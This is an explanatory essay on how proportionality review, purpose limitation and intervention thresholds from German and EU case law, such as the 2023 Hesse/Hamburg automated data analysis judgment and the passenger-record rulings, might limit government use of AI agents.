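# Proportionality review as a model for limiting what governments may do with AI

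## What the legal tests require and what AI agents do

Courts in many countries use some version of proportionality review to decide whether a government measure that restricts a right is lawful. The measure must pursue a legitimate aim, be suitable for reaching it, and be necessary, and its harm to rights must not outweigh its benefit to the public. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court can strike down statutes that conflict with the country's constitution, the Basic Law. For more than forty years it has used proportionality review to decide how far the state may search, link and interpret the data it holds on people. In doing so, the Court developed two companion tools, purpose limitation and intervention thresholds. Under purpose limitation, the state needs a separate legal justification to use data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for. An intervention threshold is the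 set of facts, such as a suspicion against a person or a danger to someone's life, that must exist before an authority may use a power.

The Court first developed these tests for officials who searched files and for software that ran searches the officials had specified. Governments have since begun to use AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over many steps and choose their own searches, tools and actions. Whether the tests can also limit agents depends on what the tests require and on what agents do that older software did not.

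### The four parts of the test

Suppose a town suffers a run of burglaries. The police propose to put cameras on every road into town, record every number plate, and keep the records for a year.

Solving burglaries is a legitimate aim, as is almost anything a police force openly proposes. Suitability is nearly as easy to show, because the cameras only have to help, and a stored plate number will sometimes place a car near a break-in. The plan fails the necessity test only if a less intrusive alternative would work equally well. Extra patrols intrude less, but they don't produce a year of searchable records, so they don't count as an alternative. The plan therefore passes three parts of the test before anyone has to consider the thousands of drivers who had nothing to do with a burglary.

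Judges consider those drivers in the fourth part, the balancing step, which German law calls proportionality in the strict sense. They weigh the severity of interference, meaning how deeply the measure cuts into a right, against the public gain. Recording a year of an entire town's car journeys to recover some jewellery is a severe interference for a small gain, so the plan would very likely fail. A small redesign would change the result. If the same cameras checked each plate against a list of stolen cars and at once deleted every plate not on it, most drivers would be almost unaffected. In the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 16 February 2023* (2023), a ruling on police data analysis, the judges likewise counted it in a measure's favour if the matching takes seconds and a non-match leads to no police action.

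Real cases tend to follow the same course. The leading one is the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 20 April 2016* (2016). It concerned the covert powers that the Federal Criminal Police Office, Germany's national police agency, had held since 2009 to combat international terrorism, including bugging homes, searching computers remotely and tapping phones. The Court dealt with legitimate aim, suitability and necessity in a few paragraphs. Preventing terrorist attacks was plainly legitimate, the powers could contribute to it, and the judges saw no milder means that would yield equally far-reaching information. Most of the rest of the very long judgment is balancing, or rules that the Court drew from balancing. In 2023 the Court again dealt briefly with the first three parts.

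The necessity step rules out a measure only if a milder one would be equally effective, and fewer alternatives can match a more powerful tool. A very capable AI system would therefore pass this step more easily than a clumsy one. Any restraint from the proportionality test must then come mostly from the balancing step, which critics distrust because judges have no common scale for privacy and safety. Some critics would prefer fixed prohibitions.

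The Court does set a few fixed prohibitions. Under the 2016 judgment, the police may never target what German law calls the core of private life, such as an intimate conversation between spouses at home, and may not use anything they overhear from it by accident. No public interest can outweigh this protection. A conversation about a specific crime falls outside the core, even between spouses. Surveillance long and complete enough to yield a profile of someone's personality also violates human dignity. Authorities have to coordinate because several measures that are each lawful could together amount to such surveillance.

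### The census judgment and purpose limitation

West Germany planned a full census for the spring of 1983. Residents could be fined if they did not state their religious affiliation, main source of income, qualifications and how they travelled to work, and the housing questions covered rent. Citizens' groups called for a boycott, according to Deutschlandmuseum's page on the protests, *Stop the census! Badge*. Several people challenged the law in the Federal Constitutional Court, which halted the census in April and gave its full ruling in December.

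That ruling, the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* (1983), recognised a right to informational self-determination, which is the right of individuals to decide, in principle, on the disclosure and use of their personal data. The judges' first argument was that people who cannot tell what others know about them will start to avoid anything conspicuous. Someone who expects the authorities to record who attends a demonstration may stay at home, and the judges considered that a loss to democracy as well as to the person.

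The second argument was that computers can join records from different sources, whereas officials once had to compile files by hand. An item that looks trivial in one file can become revealing when joined with data from another, so the Court concluded that no personal data can be considered insignificant any longer. Judging the severity of an interference therefore requires knowing what the state wants the data for and what it could link them with, as well as what the data are.

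The Court therefore required purpose limitation. The legislature must specify precisely, subject by subject, what each compulsory piece of information is for. Authorities may collect only what that purpose requires, and they may not stockpile identifiable data for undefined purposes. An overriding public interest can justify restricting the right, but only if a clear and proportionate statute authorises the restriction. The Court also required rules on deleting data and on telling people what the state does with their data. It gave independent data protection officers an important role because citizens cannot see what happens inside a computer system.

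A census fits these rules badly because its value lies entirely in uses that nobody can list beforehand. The Court made an exception for statistics but asked instead for strict confidentiality, anonymisation as early as possible, and deletion of names and other identifiers. Most of the census survived, with some extra safeguards. The Court struck down the provisions that let officials compare census answers with the civil registers and use them to correct the registers, and those that let statistical offices pass individual records to ministries and municipalities. It rejected the register comparison even though the Act had promised that nobody would use it to take measures against the person who answered.

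As an exception, the Court tolerated open-ended purposes where the state gave up the ability to trace the data back to individuals. The state cannot give up that ability when it uses software that works on a named person's file.

### How the police may reuse data

The census judgment left open the practical question of when a later use of data still serves the original purpose. The Court answered it in 2016 and still applies that answer. The Federal Criminal Police Office might, for example, tap a phone because of a suspected bomb plot and hear a caller mention a man the investigators had never heard of.

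They may follow up that name without having to show a danger again, as long as the same authority is performing the same task and protecting the same legal interests (here, lives that terrorists threaten). The Court reasoned that the threshold governs when the police may collect data and does not define what the data are for, so information from the tap can serve as a mere lead. The judges accepted that nobody could understand a terrorist network if formal rules kept every fact separate from the others.

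Suppose the caller talks about something unrelated to terrorism. Using the recording for that is a change of purpose. Under the Court's test of hypothetical re-collection, the state may do this only if it could lawfully collect the data again, by comparably intrusive means, for the new purpose. The police may therefore use the recording if the caller is planning a murder, but not if he boasts of shoplifting, even though they already have it.

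Under this test, the new purpose must be comparably weighty, but the police do not have to establish the original degree of danger again. The data need only give them a concrete basis for further inquiries in the individual case. An agency that receives the data does not need the same collection powers as the agency that sends them. It does need its own statutory authority to receive and use the data, just as the sender needs authority to pass them on. The Court calls this a double door. Earlier judges had asked only whether the new purpose was incompatible with the old one, and the 2016 majority said that its version cautiously gave the legislature more room. One dissenting judge wanted to drop the requirement of comparable weight as well, but the majority replied that purpose limitation would then mean practically nothing in public security.

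Neither relaxation applies to data from surveillance inside homes or from remote searches of computers, which the Court regards as the deepest intrusions. Every later use of such data, even by the same officers on the same task, requires the same degree of danger as the original measure, and investigators may not treat the data as a source of leads.

### The ladder of thresholds

How much the police must know before they act depends on how severe the interference is. The table lists the thresholds for preventing harm from lowest to highest. The lowest come from the 2023 judgment and most of the others from the 2016 one.

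| Threshold | Facts that must exist | What the police may then do |
|---|---|---|
| No grounds | None | No automated analysis of personal data to prevent crime |
| Purpose limitation alone | Same authority, task and protected interests as at collection | Reuse most data; run simple automated comparisons |
| Concrete lead | Data that, in the individual case, give a basis for inquiries into a comparably serious crime or danger | Use most covertly obtained data for a new purpose |
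| Identifiable danger | Specific facts that point to a foreseeable kind of harm and to particular people | Carry out most covert surveillance, remote computer searches and the most intrusive data analysis |
| Specific danger | Sufficient probability that events, left alone, will cause harm within the foreseeable future | Take traditional police measures against the person responsible |
| Acute danger | A danger that is grave both in the possible damage and in its likelihood | Carry out surveillance inside homes |

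Most disputes concern the threshold of identifiable danger. The police must have specific facts, though they need not know exactly how events will unfold. General experience and an officer's intuition that surveillance might turn something up do not count. The facts must show what type of incident could occur and that it could occur within a foreseeable time. They must also identify the people involved well enough for the police to target the measure at them. The Court set a lower threshold for terrorism. Because attackers often act alone and plan long in advance, a person's own conduct can be enough even if nobody can name the target or the date. The Court's example is someone who enters Germany after attending a terrorist training camp abroad.

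Besides meeting the factual requirement, powers that intrude deeply into private life must protect something weighty enough, such as life, liberty or the security of the state. The police may aim home surveillance and remote searches only at the person responsible for the danger. They may use other covert measures against a contact of that person, but only if the contact has a special individual link to the danger.

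Criminal investigations have their own thresholds, which depend on suspicion and the gravity of the offence. Investigators must suspect a considerable crime to fit a satellite tracker to a car, a serious crime to tap a phone, and a particularly serious crime to bug a home. When the Federal Constitutional Court (2020) reviewed a shared counter-terrorism database, it set different thresholds for the same kind of extended data use. Intelligence services must be investigating a specific action or group that warrants surveillance. Police acting preventively need an identifiable danger, and prosecutors need a suspicion based on specific facts.

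None of this binds an authority unless it is written into a clear statute. The Court gives three reasons for requiring clarity: citizens should be able to foresee what the state may do to them, officials should face real limits, and judges should have a standard for review. In 2016 the Court held one provision unconstitutional solely because it was unclear. The provision let the Federal Criminal Police Office reuse counter-terrorism data to protect witnesses and other people, but it referred only to the agency's general tasks and added no restriction. The Court also required that an independent body, such as a judge, approve most of these covert measures in advance, and that auditors check the agency's handling of data at least about every two years.

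### From database query to AI agent

An officer who types a number plate into a register and receives the owner's name is running a database query. The officer chooses the register and the search term, and the software looks for a match. The Federal Constitutional Court calls this kind of search rudimentary cross-checking, and treats it as a minor interference if it uses little data from narrowly defined sources.

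Automated data analysis goes further, using software to link and search data the state already holds in order to produce new knowledge. In the burglary case, a program might join the plate records to the crime reports and list every car that passed near three or more break-ins, a list no file contained before. Each round of comparing or linking is a matching step, and its results may feed the next. The program could then look up the owners of the listed cars, and after that the people who share an address with them. In 2023, the judges considered the interference less severe if a preset limit restricted how many such steps the software could take without human prompting, and more severe if the search started from no known fact or suspect.

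The courts use "self-learning system" to mean software that changes its own criteria through machine learning. Such software might detect that late-night journeys predict burglary, give them more weight, and later combine them with features that no detective proposed. The judges worried that after enough of these changes, nobody could check why a particular driver had come under suspicion. Germany's stricter conditions for powerful analysis developed from these distinctions.

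Unlike all of these, an AI agent chooses its own steps. *Governing with agentic AI* (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, 2026) contrasts agentic systems with earlier generative tools, which mainly respond when a user prompts them. A person sets an agentic system's goal and boundaries, and the system plans the steps and uses other tools to reach the goal. For example, an officer could tell an agent to find out who is behind the burglaries. The agent might begin with the plate records, pick out a van, look up its owner, read old case notes about the owner's brother, search the web for the brother's employer, and then draft a request for phone data. Given the same instruction a week later, it might take another route.

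An officer who runs a query decides beforehand which data the software will touch, whereas an agent makes those choices during the run, each based on the previous result. At some point between the van and the brother's employer, the agent may have moved from continued use to a new purpose, and the officer who typed the instruction could not have known that it would.

An agent also need not be a self-learning system. Its plan varies as it works, but the language model inside it usually stays fixed. A statute that excludes only software that changes its own criteria could therefore fail to exclude an agent. A test that counts the matching steps software takes without human prompting fits what agents do much better, although the judges had simpler programs in mind.

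Most of the government agents described in public documents so far do ordinary administrative work. Japan's Digital Agency runs Gennai, a generative AI platform for civil servants, and announced a trial with about 180,000 government staff in a May 2026 status report, *ガバメントAI源内の展開状況* (デジタル庁, 2026). It wants employees without technical training to turn their working knowledge into AI agent "skills" that colleagues across the ministries can reuse. According to *政府職員18万人の生成AI「源内」、AIエージェント環境の提供を開始 安全ルール「源内基準」を公表* (春夏冬, 2026), the agency began offering an environment on 20 October where officials can build and run agents themselves, and published safety rules for it. At a first workshop on 17 November, 34 officials from 27 organisations were to bring problems from their own work and build prototypes with advisers from AI companies, according to *政府職員が自らAIエージェントを試作 デジタル庁が初のワークショップ、27組織34人参加* (日本時事新聞,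 2026).

In January 2026 the British government selected the AI company Anthropic to build and pilot an assistant for GOV.UK, the state's website for public services, as Tarre (2026) reported in *Anthropic to build Claude-powered AI assistant for GOV.UK*. The assistant will first serve jobseekers. Anthropic describes it as an agentic system that guides people through government processes as well as answering questions. Use is optional, and Futurescot reported in *Anthropic to build and pilot a dedicated AI assistant tool* that the pilot was expected to start later in the year.

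The same website has a chat assistant, GOV.UK Chat, which is not an agent. It is designed to give no answers outside the scope of government guidance, according to *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026). Both systems use Anthropic's Claude models, so they differ in what the surrounding software lets the model do. This distinction may not last, since *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025) describes experimental work on handing users over from the chat to a department's own agent.

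Neither the Japanese nor the British project is a surveillance power, so some of the German tools may not apply to them. Purpose limitation began with a census and can apply to job centres as well as the police. A threshold such as identifiable danger has no obvious counterpart in a job centre, because officials there help people find work rather than prevent attacks.

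## Germany: stricter conditions for more powerful analysis

Most of the German case law on these tools concerns the police, and the fullest ruling is the Federal Constitutional Court's *Automated data analysis* judgment of 16 February 2023, on police laws in the states of Hesse and Hamburg. The Court found a central part of each law unconstitutional but did not forbid the software. It made the conditions for using the software depend on how much the analysis can reveal, so police need stronger grounds to run more powerful software. According to Bäuerle's *Neues Spiel, neues Glück* (2026), the Court had done much the same in almost three dozen earlier decisions on what security authorities may do with information, letting the instrument stand and telling the legislature to repair the law.

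### Profiling, number plates and data mining

Much of the reasoning comes from older cases, beginning with one about the search for terrorists after 11 September 2001. Some of the attackers had lived in Germany, and police forces across the country started looking for "sleepers", terrorists who live inconspicuously until they strike. They used electronic profiling, which means obtaining records from other bodies and filtering them by criteria chosen in advance. The police filtered for Muslim men aged 18 to 40 who were current or former students and came from countries with a mostly Muslim population.

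In North Rhine-Westphalia alone, universities, residents' registration offices and the Central Register of Foreigners handed over about 5.2 million records, and filtering reduced these to 11,004. The Federal Criminal Police Office gathered the results from all the states and compared them with other lists, such as holders of pilot's licences. By the time the Federal Constitutional Court (2006) ruled on a complaint from a Moroccan student in Duisburg, the search had not identified any sleepers.

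The judges still considered profiling suitable despite that poor yield, since a method that covers many people may be useful in only a few cases. They decided the matter in the balancing step, holding that profiling on this scale requires a specific danger to life, liberty or the security of the state. The general threat of terrorism after 2001 was not enough, and the police needed further facts, such as signs that someone was preparing an attack. The state's police law did contain a sufficient threshold, but the lower courts had read it too loosely, so the Court overturned their decisions.

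The Federal Constitutional Court's *Automatic number plate recognition II* (2018) dealt with cameras in Bavaria that covertly read passing number plates and compared them with police lists. The court held that these checks interfere with the rights of every driver whose plate is recorded, even if the system finds no match and deletes the plate at once. The lower courts had held the opposite in a motorist's challenge, and the Constitutional Court departed from one of its own earlier rulings. The state therefore has to justify a search with regard to everyone it covers, not only those it finds. The judges allowed the checks only for interests of at least considerable weight. They also required the police to use only comparison lists that fit the purpose of each check, and to document their grounds.

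In both cases the software searched for matches to something the police had specified. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Counter-Terrorism Database Act II* (2020) concerned data mining, in which software links entries and analyses them statistically to find connections that nobody had recorded. Since 2015 a statute had allowed police and intelligence services to mine the database they share, although apparently no authority had done so. The judges held that mining is a more severe interference than a request for information because it can produce new suspicions. They struck down the provision on mining for criminal prosecution because it did not require a suspicion based on specific facts.

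The statute did include safeguards. Authorities could mine the data only within a defined project lasting at most four years, and an independent commission generally had to approve in advance. The judges did not accept this oversight as a substitute for a threshold. Overseers can check whether an authority has followed the rules only if the statute contains them.

In 2006, the judges required a specific danger. For preventive police work, the 2020 decision required only an identifiable danger, which is one level lower, so the threshold has not simply risen as the software has grown more powerful.

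### The platform in Hesse

In 2017 Hesse bought Gotham, a data analysis program from the American company Palantir, and ran it under the name hessenDATA. The state parliament created a legal basis for it the following year. Police data in Hesse was held in separate systems, each with its own purposes and users, and the law's drafters argued that signs of imminent crimes went unnoticed as a result. They cited the NSU, a neo-Nazi group whose murders across Germany had shown how badly information flowed between systems.

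The platform drew automatically on three police databases: one of criminal investigation records, one of data kept for future preventive work, and the case management system. The police also used it to analyse phone traffic data, the contents of seized phones and internal police messages. Officers could ask to add data from other states or, with a court order, from social networks. The platform had no direct connection to the internet and used no files from Germany's domestic intelligence services.

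The case management system caused most of the difficulty. It covers police work down to traffic accidents, so it contains the names of people who report crimes, witness them or have car accidents. The state's interior ministry told the Court that nobody in the system was "uninvolved" in the police sense, because people become involved as soon as the police document anything about them.

Radio cell queries added to the volume of data. In these queries, the police ask for data on all the phones that used a particular mast during a given period. The federal data protection officer told the Court that each query brings in around 100,000 pieces of data. Police in Hesse could access two years' worth of this data, although the ministry said that officers included traffic data only when averting a danger.

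At the hearing in December 2022, the ministry reported that 2,099 people had access to hessenDATA and that the police used it in about 14,000 cases a year. In about 2,000 of these, the police were averting a danger. The other 12,000 were precautionary, meaning the police wanted to prevent serious crimes but did not have to show that any danger existed yet. The judgment is about the legal power the police used in the precautionary cases. Hamburg had passed a nearly identical law in 2019 and had never used it.

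### Why analysis needs its own justification

The police had already collected all this data lawfully, but the Federal Constitutional Court held that analysing it still interferes with people's rights. Any use beyond the original investigation needs justification under purpose limitation, and a change of purpose must also pass the test of hypothetical re-collection. The analysis itself interferes further with rights because it produces new knowledge beyond the data the police collected.

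Suppose a woman appears in three police files: as a witness to a car accident, as the owner of a stolen bicycle, and as a number in a drug dealer's phone. Each entry reveals little about her. Software that combines them may show that she was near the dealer several times, and an officer may then put her under observation, although she has done nothing to prompt it. The judges warned that combining records this way can come close to producing a full profile of a person, partly because the software fills gaps in the record with assumptions based on mere correlations.

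The judges conceded that detectives have always combined facts from different files. But purpose limitation dates from a time when people did most of the reading and linking, and a detective can read only so many files in a week. This practical limit protected people without being written into any statute, and police forces buy analysis software to overcome it. The judges considered this a legitimate aim, but concluded that purpose limitation alone may be inadequate once software removes the practical limit, so the analysis itself must also pass the balancing step.

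Officers can respect the purpose of a piece of data only if someone has labelled it with that purpose. Both states had labelling rules with wide exemptions, and everyone who addressed the point at the hearing agreed that the police were not applying labels. Hamburg's lawyer suggested that its law might exempt the analysis from purpose limitation altogether. The judges found this reading not unreasonable, because it is hard to check each item's purpose once software has merged everything into a single pool.

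Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, argues that the data pool itself seriously interferes with rights, even before anyone runs a search, because it permanently stores data on suspects, victims, witnesses and bystanders. The statutes set neither time limits for storage nor conditions for entry, and Botta considers them unconstitutional for that reason alone. The 2023 judges also counted combining previously separate data as an interference, but nearly all their detailed rules concern what happens afterwards. If Botta is right, even a strict threshold for each search would not prevent the interference with the rights of people already in the pool.

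### What makes an analysis more or less severe

The judges discussed at unusual length the factors that determine how severe an interference is. Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, read this part as guidance for legislators, who can control severity above all by choosing which datasets to include.

A law can limit the analysis to data that the police force collected itself, or at least to police data from the same state, and exclude intelligence files and data from social networks. It can also exclude biometric data and anything the police learned through especially intrusive measures such as phone taps. Deletion deadlines reduce the amount of data available, as does requiring officers to add files by hand for each analysis, while an internet connection increases it. Restricting access to a small group of staff with narrowly defined tasks is likely to reduce the number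 of searches.

The judges were especially concerned about people who have given the police no reason to suspect them. If the software wrongly flags such a person, the police may investigate them. A legislature can reduce this risk by limiting the data to suspects and their close contacts. The counter-terrorism database has such a limit, but neither Hesse nor Hamburg had adopted one.

The severity of the interference depends on the methods of analysis as well as the data. When an analysis goes beyond a simple lookup, the interference tends to grow with the number of matching steps and links between datasets, so it counts in a law's favour if it limits how many steps can run without human prompting.

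The starting point of a search also matters. In an open search, which may begin with no known facts, the software looks for statistical peculiarities in the data and then checks them against further datasets. Police trying to prevent crimes early have reason to want open searches, which are more likely to detect something when there is no case to start from. But then only the software connects a particular person with a danger. The judges held that police may not search large amounts of personal data for unknown patterns unless they have specific grounds in the individual case or the law restricts the methods.

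The severity of the interference also depends on what the analysis produces. Producing a map of dangerous places is generally a less serious interference than producing a list of people. The interference is especially severe if the software goes beyond reporting matches and rates how dangerous a particular person is.

The police may use self-learning systems only with special procedural safeguards, because the person affected and supervisors might be unable to trace a result and find the mistakes. The judges recognized that a rigidly programmed system can also be too complex for its users to follow. Software from private companies or foreign states adds the risk that outsiders could manipulate or access the data unnoticed.

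The judgment has no formula for combining these factors, and it sets no maximum for the number of matching steps or the size of the pool. A parliament that relies on limiting them therefore can't be sure in advance that its limits are strict enough.

Judges must assess a law by the most intrusive use it permits, which makes the assessment stricter than the list of factors suggests. The court judged the two states' laws by what their wording allowed, even though their police did not intend to use the powers to the full and the technology of the time could not do everything the wording allowed. Capabilities that arrive later also count if the law would let the police use them. By this reasoning, a statute that permits any method must meet the conditions for the most capable software it could cover. Today that includes AI agents, even if the drafters had never heard of them.

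### The three levels

If the interference is serious, the Federal Constitutional Court requires the same conditions as for intrusive covert surveillance. There must be an identifiable danger to a particularly weighty interest, such as life, liberty, the security of the state or infrastructure vital to society.

One of these two conditions is enough if the interference is less serious. If there is an identifiable danger, the police may use the analysis to protect interests of merely considerable weight, for instance to prevent fairly serious crimes. If a particularly weighty interest is at stake, they may use it based on facts that fall short of an identifiable danger.

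At the lowest level, purpose limitation alone may be sufficient if the law restricts the data and methods so tightly that the police learn no more about people's lives than they could realistically have found out by hand, albeit more slowly. Software that identifies dangerous places without producing information about individuals also falls at this level.

Suppose that a gang is breaking into homes and has begun to carry guns, and that three state parliaments respond with different laws.

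| Invented law | Data and methods it permits | Severity of interference | What it must require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Analysis Act | All police data, merged automatically; any method, including a score for each person's likelihood of committing a robbery | Serious | An identifiable danger to a particularly weighty interest |
| Case Search Act | The state's own police data on suspects and close contacts; searches that start from a name or number plate in an open case; two matching steps before an officer must decide whether to continue; no scores and no self-learning systems | Less serious | An identifiable danger or a particularly weighty interest |
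| Street Map Act | Places and times of past burglaries, without names, to show where the risk is highest | Little or none | Compliance with purpose limitation |

Under the Open Analysis Act, the police would need evidence such as messages in which two gang members discuss an armed raid next month before running the software. Those messages would point to a foreseeable kind of attack, to particular people and to a threat to life. The Act would be unconstitutional if it let officers run the software simply "to prevent serious crime".

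Under the Case Search Act, parliament can let the police search for burglars who threaten nobody's life if specific facts point to particular people and a foreseeable break-in. It can also let them act on thinner evidence when they fear a shooting. It can't let them search for unarmed burglars on thin evidence, because there would be neither a threat to life nor specific facts to justify the search.

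The Street Map Act would need no threshold of its own, so officers could print the map every Monday and send patrols to the streets marked in red.

The Case Search Act is the hardest of the three to classify because it depends on several limits working together. If parliament removed the cap on matching steps or let the software choose its own starting point, the interference would probably become serious again. An unrestricted AI agent chooses its own starting point and runs matching steps without a cap. Under the Court's criteria, a law that let the police use such an agent would therefore belong with the Open Analysis Act.

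### What parliament must write and what agencies may add

The Court does not take into account limits that a police force voluntarily sets on its software. A restriction lowers the threshold only if its essential content is in the statute, because interferences with fundamental rights need a statutory basis. A practical reason is that a new police chief can remove voluntary limits set by a predecessor.

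A parliament that wants to allow analysis before there is an identifiable danger must therefore itself specify which datasets the police may include and how far the software may use them automatically. It must also restrict access to particular, suitably qualified officers, unless the data are very limited from the outset.

The analysis must also exclude all data from surveillance inside homes and from remote searches of computers. It may include data from other serious intrusions only if, in the individual case, the data provide a concrete basis for inquiries into a comparably weighty danger. The police have to label or separate such data before the analysis begins, because by the time they could sort the results, the software would already have used the data.

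The rules on methods are equally strict. Parliament must expressly exclude self-learning systems and write basic rules that limit the degree of automation. Other limits, such as fixed search terms or a ban on rating people, count in the proportionality review only if their essentials are also in the statute.

Technical details change quickly, so parliament may leave them to ordinances or administrative rules. The agencies must then state their criteria in general terms, document them reliably and publish them. Courts normally clarify vague powers over time as people challenge official decisions, but people whose data the police analyse seldom find out, so such cases hardly ever reach a court. Publication is meant to compensate by restraining the agencies and giving data protection officers a standard to check them against.

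The Court's other requirements for oversight apply whatever the severity. In each case, officers must explain in writing why they are including certain datasets to prevent certain crimes. Because there are so many analyses, inspectors can check random samples, and independent data protection officers can share the work with colleagues inside the police. Complex matching tends to produce more errors, so the state may have to monitor the software's performance over time.

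For AI agents, the limit on automation would matter more than the ban on self-learning systems, because an agent with a fixed model might not count as self-learning. Police would have difficulty publishing an agent's search criteria in advance, since the agent works out many of them during the search. The judges did not consider this problem. An agency could perhaps publish limits on the agent, such as which datasets it may open and how many steps it may take, but it is unclear whether the Court would find that precise enough.

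### Why the two laws failed

Hesse and Hamburg had placed almost no limits on data or methods. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's press release on the judgment, *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), the police could create comprehensive profiles of people and groups "with just one click". The strictest conditions therefore applied, and neither law came close to meeting them. Each required only a "justified individual case" in which the analysis was necessary to prevent a crime from a long statutory list.

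Hesse replied that its police were more careful than the law required, running a precautionary analysis only if facts suggested that someone had already committed a listed crime and they expected similar crimes to follow. This approach suits serial offences, and the judges thought it could be a starting point for a future law with tighter limits on data and methods. But the existing law did not require it, and the police had already weakened it. For some types of crime, they always assumed that more offences were imminent. They also routinely treated all the data on the platform as suitable for every analysis.

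The list of crimes was another weakness because it included preparatory acts, which are punishable before they have endangered anyone. The police could therefore have used the software when they merely feared that someone might start preparing a crime.

Hamburg's parliament had tried to narrow its law by replacing "data analysis" with "data interpretation". It wanted to make clear that the software would not evaluate content autonomously, for instance with self-learning algorithms, but the judges could see no significant difference between the two terms.

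The Court declared Hamburg's provision void, since nothing suggested the police there meant to use it soon. Police in Hesse used the platform regularly but had not used its more far-reaching capabilities, so the Court allowed Hesse's provision to stay in force until the state passed a new law, or until 30 September 2023 at the latest.

In the meantime, officers could run a precautionary analysis only under conditions set by the judges. Specific facts had to support a suspicion that someone had committed a particularly serious crime. The circumstances also had to suggest that similar crimes would follow and endanger lives, physical safety or the security of the state. Officers had to confirm this in writing in each case and explain why the data they were using were suitable. They could not use anything from surveillance inside homes, remote searches, phone taps, phone traffic data, long-term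 observation, undercover investigators or informants.

The interim order thus did not require an identifiable danger. The judges based it on the police's own practice, but limited that practice to more serious crimes and excluded the most sensitive data. The rest of the judgment describes this kind of trade-off between thresholds and data limits, although the judges added that the order did not predetermine the new law. Both states have since revised their provisions, and Bäuerle describes a wave of similar legislation elsewhere in Germany.

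### What the Court left open

The judges could examine only the threshold for precautionary analysis, because the complainants had not argued their other points in enough detail. They did not decide whether Hesse and Hamburg complied with purpose limitation, although they had heard about missing labels. They also did not rule on whether the two states had adequate safeguards for complex matching and self-learning systems, or adequate rules on transparency and legal protection. The power to analyse data to avert a danger, which accounted for about 2,000 cases a year in Hesse, did not change.

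The judges left a serious gap on AI. They required special procedural safeguards before the police may use a self-learning system but did not describe them, saying only that the specific requirements were not at issue in the case.

They also left open whether parliament has to limit the data and methods at all once it requires an identifiable danger to a particularly weighty interest. A legislature could take this as permission to set a strict threshold and no other limits. The police could then run any software on any data they held as soon as they had facts that pointed to a planned attack.

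Some passages in the Federal Constitutional Court's judgment count against such a generous reading. Intrusive methods of analysis need a protective legal framework, and data from bugged homes keep their own strict conditions in every case. The judges also wrote that the purpose of an analysis limits each matching step, so the police need a separate and sound reason to bring in an unrelated dataset. If that also applies above the threshold, officers could not let an agent follow every lead merely because the search began with a real danger. But the judges made this point while discussing precautionary analysis in Hesse and may not have had the graver cases in mind.

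More than three years later, Pfeffer (2026), in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts*, still regarded many of the constitutional limits on AI in police analysis as unsettled. Pfeffer notes that these tools will regularly count as high-risk systems under the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. The German judges may soon have to return to the subject, since constitutional complaints against two of the newer statutes were pending in September 2026.

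## Europe's two supranational courts: preset criteria and human review

In June 2022, the European Union's highest court ruled out self-learning systems in a case about air passengers. Eight months later, the German judges left open which safeguards such systems need.

That court, the Court of Justice of the European Union in Luxembourg, decides what EU law means and can declare EU legislation invalid if it conflicts with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The European Court of Human Rights, in Strasbourg, hears complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. It belongs to the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU.

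Both courts use proportionality review, but the necessity step matters more in Luxembourg than in Germany, where measures seldom fail it. The Luxembourg judges ask whether an interference is "strictly necessary". To apply this test, they examine a scheme rule by rule and limit each rule to what its purpose requires. They also weigh the seriousness of the interference against the importance of the aim, as German judges do in the balancing step.

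### Screening everyone on a plane or a phone network

When someone books a flight, the airline stores a passenger name record with the itinerary, contact details, means of payment, baggage and anyone travelling on the same booking. Under a draft agreement between the EU and Canada, airlines would have sent Canada these records for every passenger on the route, so that software could assess each traveller before landing. The European Parliament asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether this was lawful. In Opinion 1/15, of July 2017, the court accepted the agreement's central idea, that a state may screen every incoming passenger even though nothing suggests that any particular passenger is dangerous.

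The judges gave two reasons. Screening is meant to find people the authorities don't yet know about, and exempting certain groups or regions would show those people how to avoid it. Also, anyone who enters Canada has to go through border checks, and the judges regarded the analysis of bookings as part of those checks.

The evidence of benefit was modest. Canada's border agency reported that passenger data had led to the arrest of 178 people among the 28 million who flew between the EU and Canada in one year. The Court considered this enough to show suitability, without discussing the grounds for the arrests or whether ordinary border checks would have led to them.

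The judges paid more attention to mistakes. The software works from unverified bookings and general models, so it will inevitably flag some of the wrong people. The Court required models specific and reliable enough to single out people who might be under reasonable suspicion. Canada could compare the records only with reliable, up-to-date databases that it used against terrorism and serious transnational crime. A person also had to re-examine every match before officials acted against the passenger. The draft failed on other points, because it would have allowed the transfer of sensitive data, such as data on religion or health, and included a free-text field for "general remarks" with no limit on the contents.

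French law let the government order telecoms companies to search for terrorist threats by running automated analysis on their customers' traffic and location data (who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said). La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, challenged the law, and the Court of Justice ruled in October 2020. FRA's *CJEU Joined Cases C-511/18, C-512/18 and C-520/18 / Judgment*, a page by the EU's fundamental rights agency, gives the main condition for such analysis: the state must face a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable. Ordinary crime, even when serious, does not meet this condition.

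The Court set no maximum duration, but an order may last only as long as strictly necessary. The government can renew it while the threat persists. A court or an independent administrative body must be able to review the order and issue a binding decision on whether the threat exists and whether the authorities observe the safeguards. This review may come after the analysis has started. But to collect one person's data in real time, the authorities need a valid reason to suspect that person of involvement in terrorism and, in principle, prior approval.

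In *La Quadrature du Net*, a threat to national security works as an intervention threshold for a whole country. If the threat is sufficiently grave, software may go through everybody's data, whereas an identifiable danger in German law has to point to particular people.

### Air passengers: databases and preset criteria

The fullest ruling on automated screening is *Ligue des droits humains*, a case brought by the Belgian human rights group of that name. An EU directive of 2016 requires every member state to have a passenger information unit, an office with close links to the police. The unit receives the records of all passengers on flights between the EU and other countries, and its software assesses the passengers before they arrive or depart. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2022) called this surveillance "continuous, untargeted and systematic". It nevertheless upheld the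 directive by reading many of its provisions much more narrowly than their wording suggested.

The Court first held that units may use the data only against terrorism and serious crime. The crime must have an objective link with air travel, though the link can be indirect. Smuggling drugs on a flight has a direct link, and a murder has an indirect one if the murderer escapes by plane, but fraud committed from a desk by someone who never flies has none.

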